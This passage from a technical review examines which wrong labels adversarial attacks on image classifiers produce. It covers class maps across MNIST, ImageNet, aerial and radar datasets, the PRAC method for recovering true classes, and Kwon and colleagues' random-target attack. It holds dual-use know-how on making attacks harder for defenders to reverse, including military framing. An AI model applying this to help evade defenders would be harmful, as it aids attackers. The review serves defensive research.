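Someone who knew the source class and had to predict the wrong label would do better, at 45.9%. The difference comes from several digits being mistaken for the same one. One attacked image in five was labelled 5, and most of these were 3s or 6s. The label 3 went to 7s, 5s and 8s at almost equal rates, so a defender who sees a 3 and guesses 7 is right only 24% of the time. A defender using the best strategy never guesses 5 or 8 and so misses every attacked 5 and 8, although images of both digits are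 clearly more likely to get some wrong labels than others.

The 36.9% is slightly too high because the same images were used to build the table and to score the guesses. It was measured on one network, with one fairly large distortion limit. A least-distortion attack on the same network might produce a different class map.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that reusing a digit's strokes is easier for an attack than building new ones. They trained a generator to draw a digit from the values inside each layer of the network, showing the features that the layer passes on. The drawing for an attacked 0 labelled 6 kept most of the 0, and the drawing for an attacked 7 labelled 3 showed a curved 7. The drawings moved gradually towards the wrong digit from layer to layer. When the researchers fed them back into the network, it recognised the source class in 52.6% of the drawings from the first layer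 and 3.5% of those from the last. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the training rewarded the generator for realistic digits that match the network's label. The last drawings would therefore look like the wrong digit whatever caused the mistake.

### Photographs in a thousand classes

Even a large experiment cannot fill in a class map for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) asked two coarser questions in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They checked whether the network already ranked the wrong label highly for the clean image, and whether that label belonged to the same branch of ImageNet's class hierarchy as the true class, as when one kind of dog is labeled as another.

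The study used 19,025 images that all seven of its networks, five convolutional networks and two vision transformers, labelled correctly, so the source class and the clean prediction are the same. The researchers ran PGD and Carlini and Wagner's method on one network, aiming at a chosen target class, and then showed the altered images to the other networks. They counted an untargeted success when another network gave a label that was neither the target nor the correct class. The study covers 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred between networks, 173,549 from PGD and 115,695 from Carlini and Wagner's method.

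The attack pushed the image towards one class on one network, and a different network then assigned it some other class, so the labels do not come from an ordinary untargeted attack. The experiment measures which wrong label a network gives when a perturbation made for a different purpose causes it to misclassify an image.

In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was among the network's top five predictions for the clean image, and in 59.6% it was among the top three. The correct class ranks first, so the top five and top three include only four and two wrong classes. If the labels had spread evenly over all 999 wrong classes, the shares would have been 0.4% and 0.2%. (The paper also gives a count of 215,717 images for the top five, which would be 74.6%, but its table and abstract both have 71%.) These results are direct evidence that runners-up are likely outputs, whereas the score-gap experiments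 in the previous section gave only indirect evidence. However, the direct evidence concerns transferred images and a generous limit of 38/255 on the change to each pixel value, about 15% of the range.

The hierarchy shows a similar pattern. The last column below is the share that would stay in the group if wrong labels were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes.

| Group | Classes in the group | Wrong labels inside the group | Inside the group under an even spread |
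|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Insects | 27 | 56.9% | 2.6% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Attacked images of canines stay in their group more often than those of hoofed mammals, but a canine has 129 other classes in its group and a hoofed mammal has only 16. Ozbulak and colleagues note that larger groups have higher rates. Hoofed mammals stayed in their group 28 times as often as they would if attacked images were spread evenly across all classes, and canines less than seven times as often. The top-five shares, which do not depend on group size, are much closer, at 75.7% for canines and 71.6% for hoofed mammals.

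Dogs also have more weight in the overall averages than their share of the photographs would suggest. One image can be counted many times, once for each successful combination of attack and networks. Canines make up 13% of the source images but 18% of the adversarial examples.

These percentages give the chance that an attacked image of a dog is labelled as a dog, but a defender who sees a dog label needs the chance that the image showed a dog. That also depends on how many attacked images of cats, bears and sofas are labelled as dogs, which the published table does not include. The result is still encouraging for a defender who would accept "some kind of dog" as an answer. Ozbulak and colleagues were more concerned with how researchers count successful attacks. They ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign, and they regard many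 untargeted successes on ImageNet as plausible mistakes.

### Aerial photographs and radar

In remote sensing, the same tendency is known as *attack selectivity*, a term from Chen, Zhu and colleagues' *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (2019). They ran FGSM and its iterative version against two networks, InceptionV1 and ResNet50, on three collections of aerial images. The smallest, UC Merced, has 100 images in each of 21 classes such as beach, forest and golf course. An attack counted as a success only if the network classified the clean image correctly and the altered one incorrectly, with a confidence above 0.7 both times.

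To find out why certain wrong classes recur, Chen and colleagues mapped the features from each network's last layer with t-SNE, a method that represents high-dimensional data in a few dimensions and places similar images near each other. In the ResNet50 examples they show, the wrong labels mostly came from the five classes whose centres lay nearest to the source class. This agrees with the nearest-boundary account, but it is an illustration with a few classes, and t-SNE preserves close neighbourhoods much better than distances between clusters.

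They also report that InceptionV1's wrong labels fell into a few classes, while ResNet50's were fairly evenly spread. If both findings about ResNet50 hold generally, its wrong labels reveal a good deal about the true class, because each source class has its own few outputs and no label dominates overall. The comparison with InceptionV1 is less reliable because the attacks succeeded only 321 times against it across all three collections, compared with 13,975 times against ResNet50. Only 13 of the successes against InceptionV1 were on UC Merced, too few to show much about the spread over that collection's 21 classes.

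Radar provides a better-controlled comparison. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) attacked radar images of ten types of military vehicle by adding up to three simulated reflectors, each shaped like the radar echo of a real structure. They tested the attack on 1,000 images, 100 of each type, that eight networks all labelled correctly. With three reflectors, it succeeded 87.2% of the time on average.

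All eight networks misclassified attacked images of each vehicle type mainly as two to five other types. The eight class maps were similar and roughly symmetric, so if networks often mistook one type for another, they often made the reverse mistake too. Peng and colleagues add that, across various attacks and networks, most attacked images of the D7 bulldozer are classified as the ZIL131 truck, the ZSU234 air-defence vehicle or the T62 tank. They conclude that the pattern depends on the data, and ultimately on the vehicles, as well as on the network and the attack.

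The measurements do not include a retrieval accuracy, but a simplified case indicates the scale. If every vehicle type spread evenly over $m$ outputs, and all ten labels occurred, the best retrieval accuracy would be $1/m$, which is 50% for two outputs per type and 20% for five. The symmetry also helps the defender, because in a perfectly symmetric class map with equally common vehicle types, every label is equally common, so no label can absorb images from all the types.

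Two later attacks imitate weather and again use the UC Merced dataset. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a black-box attack that adds artificial clouds and adjusts their shape and thickness according to the probabilities the network returns. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds fog and uses the network's gradients to shape it. Each study compared class maps for several networks and found two kinds of preference.

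Some patterns in the wrong labels depended on the network. Under clouds, VGG16 tended to label attacked images "intersection" and DenseNet121 tended to label them "sparse residential". Under fog, ResNet50 favoured "golf course" and DenseNet201 favoured "river". Other patterns involved a particular pair of classes and appeared whichever network was under attack. Clouded images of baseball diamonds were mostly labelled "golf course", and fogged images of chaparral, a type of scrubland, were mostly labelled "forest"; the classes in each pair look alike from above.

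One of these preferences helps a defender infer the true class, and the other hinders it. "Forest" is a useful clue if chaparral is its main source, but "intersection" is a poor one if VGG16 gives it to images of every kind. The same label can also be useful on one network and not on another. A false "golf course" might be evidence of a baseball diamond on one network but almost uninformative on another that gives this label to images of many classes. The published maps are also coarse, because both studies kept only a fifth of UC Merced for testing, or about 20 images per class.

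### When most images get the same few labels

Some attacks send most images to the same few classes. A *universal perturbation* is a single pattern that an attacker computes once and adds to every image. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images*, trained a network to generate such patterns for aerial photographs in 38 classes. When they attacked VGG19, it assigned more than 88% of the 9,158 test images to just three classes. The researchers also call this attack selectivity, and compare it to a targeted attack.

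A linear classifier shows how this can happen. If $v$ is the pattern, the score for class $k$ changes from $f_k(x)$ to

$$f_k(x + v) = f_k(x) + w_k \cdot v.$$

The extra term is the same for every image, so if it is much larger for one class than for the others, the network assigns almost every image to that class. An attack that computes a new change for each image can instead push that image toward the nearest wrong class. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a rough account of the experiment.

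A defender can then infer little about the source class from the wrong label. Suppose the 38 classes are equally common, so that each makes up 1/38 of the images. The defender can name only one source class for each of the three popular labels, so these guesses can be right for at most 3/38, or 7.9%, of all images. The remaining labels cover less than 12% of images, so even if the defender got all of those right, overall retrieval accuracy would be below 20%. Among images with one of the three popular labels, at most about 9% of the guesses would be correct.

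The image-filter attack in *Almost for Free* behaves similarly, since it applies the same filter to every photograph. At the weaker setting, a ResNet classified 39.1% of the successfully attacked images as "window screen" and no more than 1.6% as any other label. Other common labels were spider web, harp and shopping basket. These objects all have fine lines or meshes, which fits a filter that alters edges and texture, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

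At the stronger setting, "swing" was the most common label and "mountain bike" was second with 10.4%. The two settings shared none of their five most common labels, even though the network was the same. A defender using a table from the weaker attack would therefore be poorly prepared for the stronger one.

The correct table might not help much either. If the successful attacks came equally from all 1,000 classes, the best guess at the true class of an image labeled "window screen" would be right at most once in about 390 images, even if every successfully attacked image of one class had received that label.

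### Does the pattern belong to the data, the network or the attack?

The strongest evidence that the data explains where attacked images land is agreement between networks. The similar radar maps and the recurring pairs of landscapes both suggest that some classes are easy to confuse. Ozbulak and colleagues also found similar trends when they separated their results by attack and by pair of networks. But networks trained on the same images can share mistakes that come from that dataset, so their agreement is evidence about how the dataset divides its classes as much as about the objects themselves.

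The network is the likely cause of the differences in favourite wrong labels within each study, because the attack and the dataset stay the same. Ma and colleagues attribute these differences to the networks' different decision boundaries, and Zhuang and colleagues give much the same explanation. Comparing the clouds with the fog is less informative because the two papers name favourites for different networks. The change from "intersection" to "golf course" could therefore come from the network, the weather or both.

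The filter gives the clearest evidence that the attack influences which wrong labels appear, since changing its strength replaced all the leading labels on the same network. Universal perturbations also support this. Across these studies, attacks that tailor the change to each image tend to preserve confusions between similar classes, while attacks that treat every image alike can override them. A defender might therefore assume with some confidence that a strong pair such as chaparral and forest will also be confused on a new network, but would need new measurements to find the wrong labels a network produces most often overall or to predict the effect of a new kind of attack.

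Inconsistent terminology makes it harder to combine these results. Kwon and colleagues call the effect pattern vulnerability, remote-sensing researchers call it attack selectivity, and Ozbulak and colleagues write of "misclassification classes". Attack selectivity also covers both the tendency of attacked images from one source class to land in particular wrong classes and the same tendency across all attacked images, although usually only the first helps a defender. The remote-sensing papers build on one another, and some researchers have based defences on selectivity, but links to other fields are rare. Zheng and colleagues cite neither Kwon and colleagues nor the work on selectivity, and Peng and colleagues cite the earlier selectivity studies but not Kwon or Ozbulak. As late as 2021, Ozbulak and colleagues described the wrong classes of untargeted attacks as a topic "yet to be touched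 upon".

None of these studies reports class maps for several copies of the same network trained on the same images from different random starting points. Shu and colleagues found that adversarial regions can differ between such copies of LeNet, so some of the differences between network designs may be due to chance in training.

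## Experiments that recover the class from the label alone

Unlike the studies in the previous section, which recorded the labels that attacked images received, Li and colleagues tried to work backwards from the wrong label to the true class. Their method, PRAC (Prediction Reversal from the Adversarial Class), is the lookup from wrong label to likely true class described in the first section. They call its retrieval accuracy the *reversibility* of the attack.

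### How PRAC works

The defender starts with a reference set of clean images whose clean predictions cover all $D$ classes. For each image, the defender records the classifier's probabilities, attacks the image and notes the output class. The defender then groups the images by output class and averages the clean probabilities within each group. For output class $j$ and candidate class $k$, the result is

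$$p_j^k = \frac{1}{1 + N_j}\left(\frac{1}{D} + \sum_{x \to j} p(k \mid x)\right),$$

where $N_j$ is the number of reference images that ended in class $j$ and the sum runs over those images. When a new attacked image gets the label $j$, PRAC returns the class with the highest $p_j^k$, or the five highest if the defender may name five.

The term $1/D$ acts like one extra image for which every class is equally likely. It adds the same amount to every class, so it never changes their order. It matters only when no reference image ended in class $j$, because every class then has probability $1/D$ and the defender can only guess.

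Take a made-up classifier that knows only the digits 4, 7 and 9, and suppose that three reference images became 9s.

| | 4 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities, image A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Clean probabilities, image B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Clean probabilities, image C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Sum, plus 1/3 | 1.28 | 2.03 | 0.68 |
| Divided by 1 + 3 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

When the wrong label is 9, PRAC therefore infers that the true class is 7. Li and colleagues compare PRAC with a simpler baseline that counts clean predictions. In this example, the counts are two 4s and one 7, so the baseline predicts 4.

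Counting gives a low-confidence prediction as much weight as a high-confidence one, although low-confidence predictions are more often wrong. If the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, so that images with a probability of 0.4 for 7 are 7s 40% of the time, the average that PRAC computes estimates the fraction of images in the group that belong to each class. PRAC should then be better than counting at identifying the source class, but not necessarily the clean prediction.

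The results on photographs of scenes fit this expectation. With five guesses against N-FGSM on ResNet-50, PRAC's answers included the source class 32.82% of the time and the baseline's 25.32%. Against L-FGSM, the figures were 15.42% and 11.90%. The two methods were almost level at recovering the clean prediction, but this comparison is doubtful because the baseline's scores are identical on all three networks (37.65% for N-FGSM and 17.92% for L-FGSM), which is very unlikely for different networks.

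Some of PRAC's advantage against N-FGSM may come from its formula allowing the output class itself as an answer. The baseline can never return that class, because a successful attack always moves the label away from the clean prediction. But when the clean prediction was wrong, the new label is sometimes right, and PRAC gets credit if its five answers include it. This can't explain the advantage against L-FGSM, whose output is almost never the source class. A defender whose reference images have reliable true labels could also count source classes directly, which neither method does.

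### Handwritten digits

For MNIST, Li and colleagues built the record by attacking LeNet with N-FGSM on the training images, then tried to reverse the same attack on the 10,000 test images. PRAC recovered the clean prediction for 40.15% of them. A random guess among the nine digits other than the output class would be right 11.11% of the time.

PRAC identified the source class almost as often, for 39.80% of the images, because LeNet misclassifies few clean digits. After the attack, 140 images still had their true digit as the label. If PRAC was wrong on all of those, it recovered the true digit for 40.4% of the other 9,860.

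PRAC's 40.15% is close to the 36.9% calculated in the previous section from Zheng and colleagues' class map, which came from a different network and a PGD attack. Unlike the 36.9%, it comes from images that were not used to build the record.

Individual pairs of digits are less consistent. In PRAC's record, most images that ended in the tenth class came from the first. If the classes follow the order of the digits, most of those false 9s were 0s. The false 9s were mostly 4s in Zheng and colleagues' experiment and 7s in the example from Kwon and colleagues.

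### Scenes in 365 classes

The larger test used Places365 and three networks. On clean images, the older AlexNet had 46.76% accuracy, ResNet-18 had 52.67%, and ResNet-50 had 54.25%. Li and colleagues split the validation images into two sets of 18,250, one for the record and one for the test, each with 50 images per source class. There are 132,860 possible pairs of clean prediction and output class, so the record has no example of most of them.

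The table shows how often PRAC named the clean prediction on ResNet-50.

| Attack | One guess | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 18.68% | 44.48% |
| N-FGSM | 16.30% | 37.70% |
| L-FGSM | 6.04% | 18.22% |
| R-FGSM | 0.31% | 1.37% |
| Chance | 0.27% | 1.37% |

PRAC was right less often than on MNIST, but chance accuracy is also far lower with 365 classes. Its 18.68% accuracy against DeepFool is 68 times chance, while its 40.15% on MNIST is less than four times chance.

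R-FGSM draws its target at random, so the wrong label gave PRAC no usable information about the true class. PRAC's success rate of 0.31% on ResNet-50 is about 57 images, while chance would give 50, a difference well within sampling error. The paper's text gives a range of 0.10% to 0.17% across the three networks, but its results table gives 0.15% to 0.31%. The range in the text matches a different column, which shows how often the attacked image received its true label.

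The 0.10% in that column is close to what chance predicts. ResNet-50 misclassifies 45.75% of the clean images, and for each of those the random draw has a 1 in 364 chance of picking the true class, which gives 0.13% overall. The conclusion is the same whichever column the reader uses.

The group had expected this pattern. In *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection*, Sanchez-Matilla, Li and colleagues (2020) warned that a defender could reverse an attack that targets the least likely class, but called the risk negligible for a random target. PRAC measured the risk in both cases.

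### Why some attacks are easier to reverse

PRAC reverses L-FGSM only 6.04% of the time, even though L-FGSM follows a fixed rule. The rule determines the target for a given image, but the defender has to infer the image's class from the target, and many classes can share a target. For example, photographs of kitchens, bedrooms and offices might all have "glacier" as their least likely class, so a defender who sees "glacier" must choose among them.

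If, as in the theory section, each of 365 equally common classes had one fixed output, a best retrieval accuracy of 6.04% would correspond to only 22 distinct outputs. But 22 is not an estimate of how many targets L-FGSM used, because two images of the same class, such as two kitchens, can have different least likely classes.

DeepFool is the easiest attack to reverse, probably because it moves an image just past the nearest decision boundary. On ResNet-50, 65.79% of the wrong labels it produced were the runner-up class on the clean image, compared with 41.10% for N-FGSM. Another 26.31% of DeepFool's labels had ranked third to fifth. Images of the same scene tend to have similar runners-up, so the wrong labels for each true class are concentrated in a few classes.

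The DeepFool shares seem to rest on very few images. Every figure for the two ResNets is a multiple of 1/76, including 51/76 (67.11%) for ResNet-18 and 50/76 (65.79%) for ResNet-50. A sample of 76 images has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to separate DeepFool from N-FGSM, but the two ResNets differ by only one image. For AlexNet, the shares for the second to fifth places add up to 94.68%, although the paper gives their total as 97.14%.

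An attack can be hard to reverse even when its output is usually the runner-up class. DeepFool's output was the runner-up most often on AlexNet (73.40%), yet PRAC's retrieval accuracy was lowest there (15.48%). The same label may be the runner-up for images from many classes.

An attacker can make N-FGSM harder to reverse by continuing until the wrong class reaches a minimum probability. Li and colleagues tested this on AlexNet:

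| Minimum probability of the wrong class | One guess | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.80% | 37.34% |
| 0.6 | 10.34% | 24.48% |
| 0.7 | 9.52% | 23.06% |
| 0.8 | 8.77% | 22.23% |
| 0.9 | 8.29% | 21.59% |

Without a minimum, the wrong class had an average probability of 0.48. Li and colleagues believe that the class an image would normally fall into often cannot reach a much higher probability, so the attack ends in a different class and the usual pattern weakens. They did not count how many images changed output class, so this explanation is untested. It fits the results, though, since nearly three quarters of the drop occurs between no minimum and a minimum of 0.6.

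Requiring high confidence protects the true class much less than choosing a random target does. Even at a required confidence of 0.9, PRAC is right about 30 times as often as chance. The extra steps may also change the image more, but the paper does not report distortion for this experiment.

Li and colleagues conclude that reversibility is a property of the attack and not of the classifier, because the results were similar on all three networks. The differences between attacks are larger than those between networks. But retrieval accuracy for DeepFool rose from 15.48% on AlexNet to 18.68% on ResNet-50, and with roughly 18,000 test images that gap is unlikely to be chance.

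Two networks with similar retrieval accuracy could still have different class maps. In the cloud experiments of Ma and colleagues, the most common wrong labels depended on the network. The wrong label could reveal the true class 16% of the time on each of two networks, even if the same label points to different classes on each. To check whether the maps match, a researcher would have to build the record on one network and use it on another, which the PRAC experiments did not do.

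### The label against the classifier's own scores

A defender usually has the classifier's scores for the attacked image as well as the predicted label. The next table shows how often the true class is among the attacked ResNet-50's top predictions, and how often PRAC identifies it.

| Attack | ResNet-50, top prediction | PRAC, one guess | ResNet-50, top five | PRAC, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
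| DeepFool | 42.54% | 13.15% | 82.59% | 36.48% |
| N-FGSM | 16.72% | 12.52% | 64.06% | 32.82% |
| L-FGSM | 0.01% | 5.07% | 0.70% | 15.42% |
| R-FGSM | 0.10% | 0.33% | 9.30% | 1.34% |

With ResNet-50, a defender who wants the true class after a DeepFool or N-FGSM attack would do better to accept the network's new label than to use PRAC. ResNet-50 misclassifies almost half of the clean images, and pushing one of those to its runner-up class sometimes corrects the mistake. On MNIST, however, the label after N-FGSM was right for only 1.40% of images, while PRAC was right for 39.80%. PRAC is also the better choice for a defender who wants the clean prediction, since a successful attack always changes that prediction.

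DeepFool's 42.54% is too high for this explanation alone to account for. If every attack had changed the clean prediction, the new label could have been right only for the 45.75% of images that ResNet-50 had got wrong, and DeepFool would have had to change the label to the true class for 93% of them. Yet the true class was in second to fifth place for only about two thirds of those images. Some of the DeepFool images in this comparison probably kept their original label, which inflates the measured accuracy of the classifier's top prediction.

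With five guesses, the scores' advantage is too large to depend on that. DeepFool barely changes the ranking, since the true class was among ResNet-50's top five for 84.98% of clean images and 82.59% of attacked ones. N-FGSM changes it more, but the classifier's top five still contain the true class almost twice as often as PRAC's five guesses.

L-FGSM raises the probability of the least likely class and also pushes down the true class, which stays in the top five for only 0.70% of images. PRAC succeeds more often, at 15.42%, because the true class can sometimes be inferred from how the attack chose the label. Li and colleagues take the gap between these two figures as a warning to attack designers that an attack can reduce the classifier's accuracy to almost nothing and still be partly reversible.

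In the R-FGSM row, the random target makes the label useless to PRAC, but the attacked classifier's top five classes include the true class 9.30% of the time, about seven times chance. Drawing the target at random therefore hides the true class from a defender who has only the label, but leaves some information about it in the scores.

### What the defender has to know

PRAC needs examples of the same attack on the same classifier, along with the clean probabilities of each reference image. A collection of attacked images captured in use is therefore not enough. Li and colleagues suggest that a defender could label a set of adversarial examples, but this would supply their source classes and not the clean probabilities that the formula averages. In practice, the defender would have to obtain the attack and run it on known images.

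How much a mismatch matters depends on the class. *Adversarial Ink* (2023) compares two attack algorithms on handwritten digits. Each tries every wrong digit as a target and keeps the one that needs the smallest change to the image. For a 9, one algorithm most often chose a 7 (42% of cases) and the other a 4 (63%). For a 3, both most often chose a 5 (57% and 48%). A record from the wrong algorithm would therefore still contain some useful pairs, but the defender would not know which ones.

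Changing an attack's strength can cause the same problem, as with the filter in *Almost for Free*. PRAC's experiments avoided such mismatches by using the same attack for the record and the test, and on Places365 every source class was equally common in both sets.

PRAC also assumes that the defender knows the image was attacked, so its retrieval accuracies do not include errors on clean images that a detector wrongly flagged.

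### Related methods and later work

PRAC appears to have no replications from 2023 to 2026, and no successors that use only the wrong label. Work on recovering the original class has continued, but it uses more information about each image than the wrong label alone.

A slightly earlier method keeps the idea of a class map but makes a new one for every image. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, trained a second network that takes the image and produces a table of probabilities,

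$$T_{ij}(x') = P(\text{source class } j \mid \text{label } i,\ \text{image } x').$$

Multiplying the classifier's probabilities by this table gives corrected probabilities. The second network learns from both clean and attacked images, so the method does not need a separate detector.

On CIFAR-10, this correction raised accuracy from 0% to between 78% and 81% against five attacks, and accuracy on clean images was 89%. It was trained only on PGD images, so it did not need examples of every attack. It also reached 68% to 72% on two other network designs without retraining. However, all of these attacks targeted only the classifier. When Zhou and colleagues used defence-aware attacks on the classifier and the correction together, accuracy fell to between 11% and 45%, even though they had trained both networks against such attacks.

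It is hard to tell how much the wrong label contributes to these results, because the second network is a full ResNet-18 that receives all the pixels and could learn to recognise the object without much help from the label. PRAC is less accurate, but whatever it recovers must come from the label.

The closest recent work, *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026), attacks the adversarial image again instead of using the class map. It uses the classifier's gradients to lower the wrong label's score until the label changes, then takes the new label as its estimate of the true class. This works when the first attack stopped just past the true class's boundary, so that the shortest way out of the wrong region leads back to the true class. The defender needs the network's parameters and a detector for attacked images, but no examples of the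 attack.

Morimoto and colleagues tested seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each combination of attack and dataset. They used only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The method recovered the true class in at least 91% of cases for every combination. It succeeded for 99.9% of MNIST images attacked with iterative FGSM, while PRAC reversed the same type of attack for only 40.15% of images. The networks and attack settings differed, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

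Targeted attacks were harder for it to undo. When a one-step FGSM attack aimed at the classifier's fifth-ranked class, its success rate on MNIST fell to 17%, because the attack had moved the image far from its starting region. Against Carlini and Wagner's method, which makes much smaller changes, its success rate for the same targets was still about 94%. A random target can therefore defeat the lookup in PRAC and still leave an image that a second attack could return to its source class, at least when the target is among the classifier's top few classes. Morimoto and colleagues did not test targets ranked below fifth, where most random draws would fall on ImageNet.

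## The random untargeted attack and its experiments

The idea of drawing the wrong class at random, so that a defender cannot guess the true one, comes from military research. Hyun Kwon, Yongchul Kim, Hyunsoo Yoon and Daeseon Choi presented it in *Fooling a Neural Network in Military Environments* at MILCOM, a military communications conference, in October 2018. They called the tendency of attacked images to land in a few predictable classes a "pattern problem". In December the journal *Symmetry* published an extended version, *Random Untargeted Adversarial Example on Deep Neural Network*, which renamed the problem "pattern vulnerability" and added a test of hidden messages on human subjects.

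Kwon and colleagues expected neural networks to take over more of the work of drones, surveillance and command systems. In that setting the defender is an enemy, who can undo the attack by working out the source class, even if the classifier is no more robust. In one of their examples, an enemy vehicle mistakes an altered U-turn sign for another sign. If the vehicle always made the same mistake, the enemy could learn to infer the original sign. Kwon and colleagues advise attackers who don't need to hide the source class to use an ordinary untargeted attack.

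Kwon and colleagues focus on untargeted attacks because these are faster than targeted ones and distort the image less, but their proposed remedy is to target a specific class, which gives up some of that advantage.

### The evidence for a pattern

To show the pattern, Kwon and colleagues ran the untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's method on MNIST and made 100 adversarial examples from each digit. They attacked a small convolutional network that labelled 99.25% of clean test digits correctly. In the resulting class map, a few outputs for each digit were much more common than the rest. They explain this by saying that some wrong classes are easier to reach than others, which agrees with the nearest-boundary account.

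A hundred images per digit is enough for this purpose. If the nine wrong classes were equally likely, each would receive about 11 of a digit's images, with a standard deviation of about 3. One class would almost never receive 40 by chance.

The map supports a narrower claim than Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that a defender can accurately detect the original class. They compared the wrong labels that each source class produces, but a defender starts with a wrong label and has to compare the source classes that could have produced it. They did not calculate how often a defender would be right, either for this attack or for their own.

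### How the attack works

The attacker has white-box access and starts with an image $x$ of source class $y$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a class $r$ at random from all classes except $y$.
2. Start with no change to the image.
3. Calculate the loss below and adjust the image slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat step 3 a fixed number of times, 500 for MNIST and 6,000 for CIFAR-10.

$$\text{loss} = D(x, x^*) + c \cdot \Big(\max_{j \neq r} Z_j(x^*) - Z_r(x^*)\Big)$$

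This is nearly the loss from Carlini and Wagner's method. Its second term, the attack loss, turns negative once the logit of $r$ exceeds all the others. Suppose the source class is 7, the draw gives 2, and the clean image has logits of 6 for class 7, 4 for class 9 and 1 for class 2. The attack loss is then $6 - 1 = 5$. If the logits later reach 3.9, 3.5 and 4.0, the attack loss is $3.9 - 4.0 = -0.1$ and the classifier labels the image 2. The source class affects only the draw, and after that the loss handles class 7 in the same way as every other class except 2.

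The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. It matters more here than in Carlini and Wagner's attack, which stops the attack loss from falling below a set value. Kwon and colleagues' loss, as printed, has no such limit, so the attack can keep lowering it by pushing $r$ further ahead.

A linear classifier shows the effect. Let the target trail the leading class by $g$, let $a$ be the norm of the difference between their weights, and ignore the other classes. With the squared Euclidean distance as the first term, a step of length $s$ in the best direction gives a loss of

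$$s^2 + c\,(g - a s),$$

which is lowest at $s = ca/2$. The best step does not depend on $g$. With $a = 2$ and $c = 1$, the attack moves every image by 1. An image that trails by 1 needed a step of only 0.5, and an image that trails by 3 needed 1.5 and keeps its old label. With a floor at zero, the first image would stop at 0.5. A separate search for the smallest workable $c$ for each image solves both problems. Kwon and colleagues mention only a starting value of 1 for $c$, but since they report that every attack succeeded, they presumably adjusted it.

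### A targeted attack with a random target

Despite its name, the attack solves the ordinary targeted problem, with $r$ as the target, and is essentially Carlini and Wagner's "average case". Kwon and colleagues say that they modified Carlini and Wagner's method, but they compare their attack only with the untargeted forms of that method. A comparison with the average case would have been between two attacks that differ only in details of the optimisation.

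Kwon and colleagues use the random draw for a new purpose, which is to deprive a defender of a clue that the output class might give. Carlini and Wagner did not consider this clue.

### How much more the image changes

For the main experiment, Kwon and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network, a deeper convolutional network called VGG19, had 91.24% accuracy on clean images. The attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean distortion of the new attack and of three untargeted versions of Carlini and Wagner's method, each of which minimises a different distance. The $L_0$ distance is the number of changed pixels.

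| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random target | 1.99 | 42.32 |
| Untargeted, minimises $L_2$ | 1.40 | 27.41 |
| Untargeted, minimises $L_\infty$ | 2.16 | 47.21 |
| Untargeted, minimises $L_0$ | 2.51 | 49.92 |

The random-target attack minimises $L_2$, so the most informative comparison is with the $L_2$ version. The random target raised the mean distortion by 42% on MNIST and by 54% on CIFAR-10. Kwon and colleagues also point out that their attack distorts images less than the other two versions, but this is not much of an advantage, since those versions minimise a different distance and naturally score worse on $L_2$.

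Distortion varied widely around the averages. On MNIST it ranged from 0.025 to 5.494, with a standard deviation of 0.713, and on CIFAR-10 from 0.004 to 177.4, with a standard deviation of 24.58. Some of the smallest values may come from images that the classifier had already misclassified as the randomly drawn class. The formal problem excludes such images, but Kwon and colleagues describe the test images only as random. At 91.24% accuracy, about 88 of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images would be misclassified before the attack, and for about ten of those the drawn class would match the wrong label.

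Kwon and colleagues also list 500 iterations as the number required for MNIST and 6,000 for CIFAR-10. But they set these numbers in advance and used a learning rate ten times smaller for CIFAR-10, so the difference does not measure how hard the photographs were to attack. They report no running times for the untargeted attacks, so any loss of speed is unknown.

### What the distortion figures measure

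The units are uncertain. Kwon and colleagues describe their distortion as $L_2$ but define it as

$$\sum_i \sqrt{(x_i^* - x_i)^2}.$$

The square root of a squared number is its absolute value, so this formula gives the sum of the absolute changes, not the Euclidean distance. Their formula for $L_0$ is the same sum, and in one place they describe the distortion term of their own loss as $L_0$.

They also state that they scaled pixel values to a range from 0 to 1. On that scale, the Euclidean distance between two CIFAR-10 images is at most $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, the distance between a black image and a white one. The reported maximum of 177.4 is more than three times as large, so on CIFAR-10 either the distance is not Euclidean or the scale is not 0 to 1.

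The MNIST figures look Euclidean. Carlini and Wagner used a network of the same design and found mean $L_2$ distances of 1.36 for the easiest target and 1.76 for a random one, close to the 1.40 and 1.99 in the table. The printed formula would give larger numbers, because when no pixel can change by more than 1, the sum of the absolute changes is at least the sum of their squares. A mean Euclidean distance of 1.76 therefore implies a mean sum of absolute changes of at least $1.76^2 \approx 3.1$.

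A pixel scale from 0 to 255 would explain most of the CIFAR-10 distances. Dividing by 255 gives means of 0.11 and 0.17 instead of 27.41 and 42.32, and a maximum of 0.70. These values are at least of the right order of magnitude, since Carlini and Wagner report 0.17 for the easiest target and 0.33 for a random one on a different CIFAR-10 network. Kwon and colleagues attribute the larger distances for CIFAR-10 to its greater number of pixel values. But four times as many values, each changed by the same amount, would only double the Euclidean distance, and the reported means differ by a factor of 21.

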